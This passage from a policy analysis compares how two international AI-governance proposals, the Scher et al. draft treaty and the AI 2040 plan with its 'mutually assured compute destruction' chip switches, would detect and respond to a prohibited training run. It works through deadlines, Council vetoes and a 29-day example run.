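An agreement could relieve some of that pressure by specifying in advance who may respond to a violation, how, and how soon. Most proposals don't specify all of this. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals only up to the point of detection, and leave other researchers to work out what should trigger a response and how the parties would settle disputes.

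Of the eight proposals, six include challenge inspections and six include kill switches or offline licences. But a kill switch is useful against a violator only if the agreement also specifies who may use it and on what evidence.

Two of the proposals would also give the other parties more time to respond by limiting computing speed. Both prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. One also prohibits speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the other allows ten times as much. A cluster always running at its full rated speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the lower speed limit and 116 days at the higher one. To finish sooner, a violator would first have to assemble a faster cluster than the agreement allows, which might give the other parties an earlier warning.

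Two drafts describe the response in more detail. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for some of the steps. The AI 2040 plan would instead let the United States and China shut down each other's AI chips.

### Five days to explain, and no deadline for a ruling

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these would have openly released weights. The parties couldn't stop people from using such models, but they could prohibit large modifications. A violator that skipped pretraining and used the 3,000 chips in the opening case to train an existing model further would break this lower limit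 in about a day.

A party that suspects a violation would complain to the accused state and inform the agreement's Executive Council. The procedure would then continue as follows.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours |
| Accused state explains itself | 5 days |
| Council orders a challenge inspection | None |
| Accused state gives inspectors access | 24 hours after the order |
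| Inspectors report | None |
| Council decides whether there was a violation | None |

Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. They cut this to five days because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even that may be too long. They hope the procedure is fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling before using force. But every deadline in the table applies to the accused state, and the Council has no time limit for ordering the inspection or judging the evidence.

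The Council might also never reach a decision. It would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could order an inspection or find a violation only by consensus. If either country violated the agreement, it could block both steps, whereas the chemical weapons treaty excludes the accused state from the vote on an inspection. Scher and colleagues would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it began, so either country could also prevent a lawful run.

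If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The agreement's technical body could act earlier. It could order a laboratory to pause a monitored run that showed worrying capabilities, or require chips to stay off if it could no longer verify their use. However, either Council member could veto these orders, and a government that backed the violation could tell its laboratory to ignore them.

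The veto would interfere less with confirming a violation, because the United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learned. Either could therefore confirm a violation on its own while the Council was deadlocked.

Any party may also act alone under the article on "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the agreement. Scher and colleagues presume that unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so evidence of the prohibited run would be enough. The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attack. They are a last resort, after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a party can skip those steps in an emergency or when time is short, which would presumably cover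 a run with only weeks left.

The acting state would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties, including the violator, would have promised not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues specify these terms because they consider the threat of force central to the agreement, and because clear conditions may prevent the misuse of force. The promise and the review are weak safeguards in a dispute between the two Council members, because each could veto an unfavourable review, and a government that had already broken the training limit might also break its promise not to retaliate.

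A violator couldn't escape these measures by leaving the agreement. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and remove or disable its large chip clusters during that time. Even after it left, the remaining members could use force if it tried to develop superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues considered stronger safeguards against withdrawal but left them out of the draft to keep its deterrent measures to a minimum. Under these safeguards, the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, require several countries to license every chip, or move important AI infrastructure to third countries where others could seize or destroy it. The AI 2040 plan relies on similar ideas.

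### Mutually assured compute destruction

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published AI 2040, a recommendation in the form of a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in secure data centres that both sides can audit. The designers wanted a deal that would work even if each country expected the other to cheat whenever it could.

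Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is the response to a breach. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* outlines the American half of the arrangement, and the Chinese half gives the United States a similar hold over China. Step by step, it would work roughly like this:

1. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia. Mongolia borders China, so Chinese forces could presumably reach them easily.
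2. The American chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China.
3. If China detects that the United States has broken the deal, it can stop sending the messages, and the chips stop working.
4. The United States can then do the same to China's chips.

Either government could start this on its own, so a violator could not veto it. As with offline licences, the speed would depend on how often the chips needed a message to keep running. If they needed one every day, all the chips would stop within a day of the decision.

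Chips that stop when the messages stop could start again if the messages resumed. Destroying them would require another measure, such as a mechanism that ruins the chips or an attack on the data centres.

The plan needs this threat partly because it restricts AI research but lets both countries keep adding chips. If the deal collapsed, they could use those chips, which Forethought calls "dry tinder", to develop more capable AI, and the race would resume at a much faster pace than before. Someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in extinction has little to lose from a faster one. But if the risk from an ordinary race were only 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would have kept progress slow, the extra chips could make the collapse far more dangerous. MACD would remove much of this computing power when the deal failed.

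### Chips that the switch doesn't reach

A government can withhold messages only from chips that were built or modified to need them. If the violator trained on hidden chips, MACD would shut down its lawful AI services but not the prohibited run. The threat of that shutdown might still deter a government that was unwilling to lose those services.

The plan therefore also depends on secret projects being slow. One branch of the scenario assumes a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research, so the open laboratories have about 200 times as many as the secret one. The plan describes computing power as a key driver of progress. It aims for most progress during the deal to come from additional chips, because a secret project could copy published algorithms but not chips.

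In the scenario, the secret project apparently would not reach superintelligence until the mid-2040s. One reader asked why the last year's worth of work would take it more than ten years, especially since the plan makes nearly all AI research public. The answer was again the shortage of chips. If progress depended on chips alone, the project would need 200 years to do what the open laboratories do in one, so a delay of a decade or more is plausible even if copied algorithms help a lot.

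The 500,000 figure is uncertain. The authors' median estimate of what China could divert is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that the United States detects the project. They say their team members had different intuitions about secret projects. They expect such projects to be more dangerous if the deal starts late, when AI is already speeding up its own development. By 2040, they expect lie detectors and better monitoring to show with high confidence that no secret project exists.

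A secret project that is slow to reach superintelligence could still break a training limit quickly. At 40 percent utilisation, 500,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. In 29 days they could perform about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4's training took. Responders might therefore have years to prevent superintelligence, but only weeks to prevent a model trained on Grok 4's scale.

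### Between a complaint and destruction

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has elaborate arrangements for destroying chips but no procedure for settling disputes before chips are destroyed. Its main example comes from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

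The critic compares this to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and argues that governments would hesitate to sign if a failed negotiation could cost them a growing part of their economies. Agreements normally narrow what the parties have to bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do. The critic also doubts that the gap would be easy to fill, because a procedure that satisfied either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

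One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had made the best choice. They would gladly adopt a better mechanism if somebody proposed one. Even without one, the author argued, open research combined with MACD would significantly improve on the present situation.

That may be true, but the lack of those steps would also slow the response, because a more damaging response needs stronger evidence. If a mistaken use of MACD would do 20 times as much harm as a correct use would do good, the government should be more than 95 percent sure of the violation. Two positive tests gave only 87 percent confidence in the earlier example, so the government would have to wait for a third. It could take a milder first step on the evidence it already had.

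The critic later added that a government could use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. For instance, if the United States lost 20 percent of its output and China lost 5 percent, China would be poorer but stronger relative to the United States. An unstable leader might also trigger the exchange for no good reason, and a government that foresaw either danger might refuse to sign. The threat of retaliation deters such misuse only if both sides would lose heavily, so deterrence could fail as the two economies changed.

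The critic also argued that MACD lacks the clear warning that supports nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they often disagree. A numerical limit on training computation would help, but it would not settle a dispute about a method, like the one in the scenario.

### A 29-day run under both drafts

Suppose a state uses 100,000 H100s for a prohibited run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 29 days. Another government confirms the violation on day 10, so 19 days remain. As in the opening case, that government needs ten days to decide on a response. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it has a strike ready that takes one day. Under AI 2040, chips need a daily message.

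The Council has no deadlines, so its pace is a guess. The table assumes two days to order an inspection after the accused state's explanation, four days to carry it out, and two days to reach a finding. With one day for access, the finding comes on day 24.

| Draft | What the responding government does | Response takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Decides at once and acts alone | Day 21 | In time |
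| Scher and colleagues | Waits for the explanation, then decides | Day 26 | In time |
| Scher and colleagues | Decides while the Council investigates, then acts on its finding | Day 25 | In time |
| Scher and colleagues | Waits for the Council's finding, then decides | Day 35 | 6 days late |
| AI 2040 | Decides at once; the run uses declared chips | Day 21 | In time |
| AI 2040 | Bargains for ten days, then decides; the run uses declared chips | Day 31 | 2 days late |
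| AI 2040 | Decides at once; the run uses hidden chips | Never | Run ends on day 29 |

Under the treaty draft, a government that waits for the Council's finding before it starts deciding how to respond will act too late, even though the Council works quickly. Requesting an inspection immediately, instead of waiting for the explanation, would save five days, but the response would still come a day late. To act in time, the government has to decide for itself while the Council is still investigating. If the violator is the United States or China, the Council may never reach a finding, and the other country has to choose between acting alone and letting the training run finish.

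Some responses that count as in time would still leave the violator with a nearly finished model, since the run is 72 percent complete on day 21 and 90 percent on day 26. A strike might also hit only one site. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are, so the violator could try to continue from a checkpoint at another one. MACD would instead stop all the violator's declared chips at once, leaving only hidden ones to finish the run. But it would also stop lawful services on those chips, and the responding country would have to expect to lose its own.

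Daley recommends a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, which would provide some intermediate steps, but he gives no timetable. Unlike a cap, the agreement he considers would allow very large runs as long as the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. Enhanced inspection, one of his suggested consequences, could therefore bring a secret run into compliance while training continued. Under a cap, inspectors could only confirm that the run had to stop. Suspending market access, his other example, would do little within 19 days.

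A temporary halt would suit a cap better, and the two drafts together contain the provisions for one. Scher and colleagues' technical body can order a pause, but the violator's government can ignore or veto it. The rival could enforce the order by withholding the messages in AI 2040 from the suspected data centre alone and resuming them a week later. A seven-day pause that began before day 29 would move the end of the run to day 36. Even the slowest response under the treaty draft, on day 35, would then come a day before the run ended.
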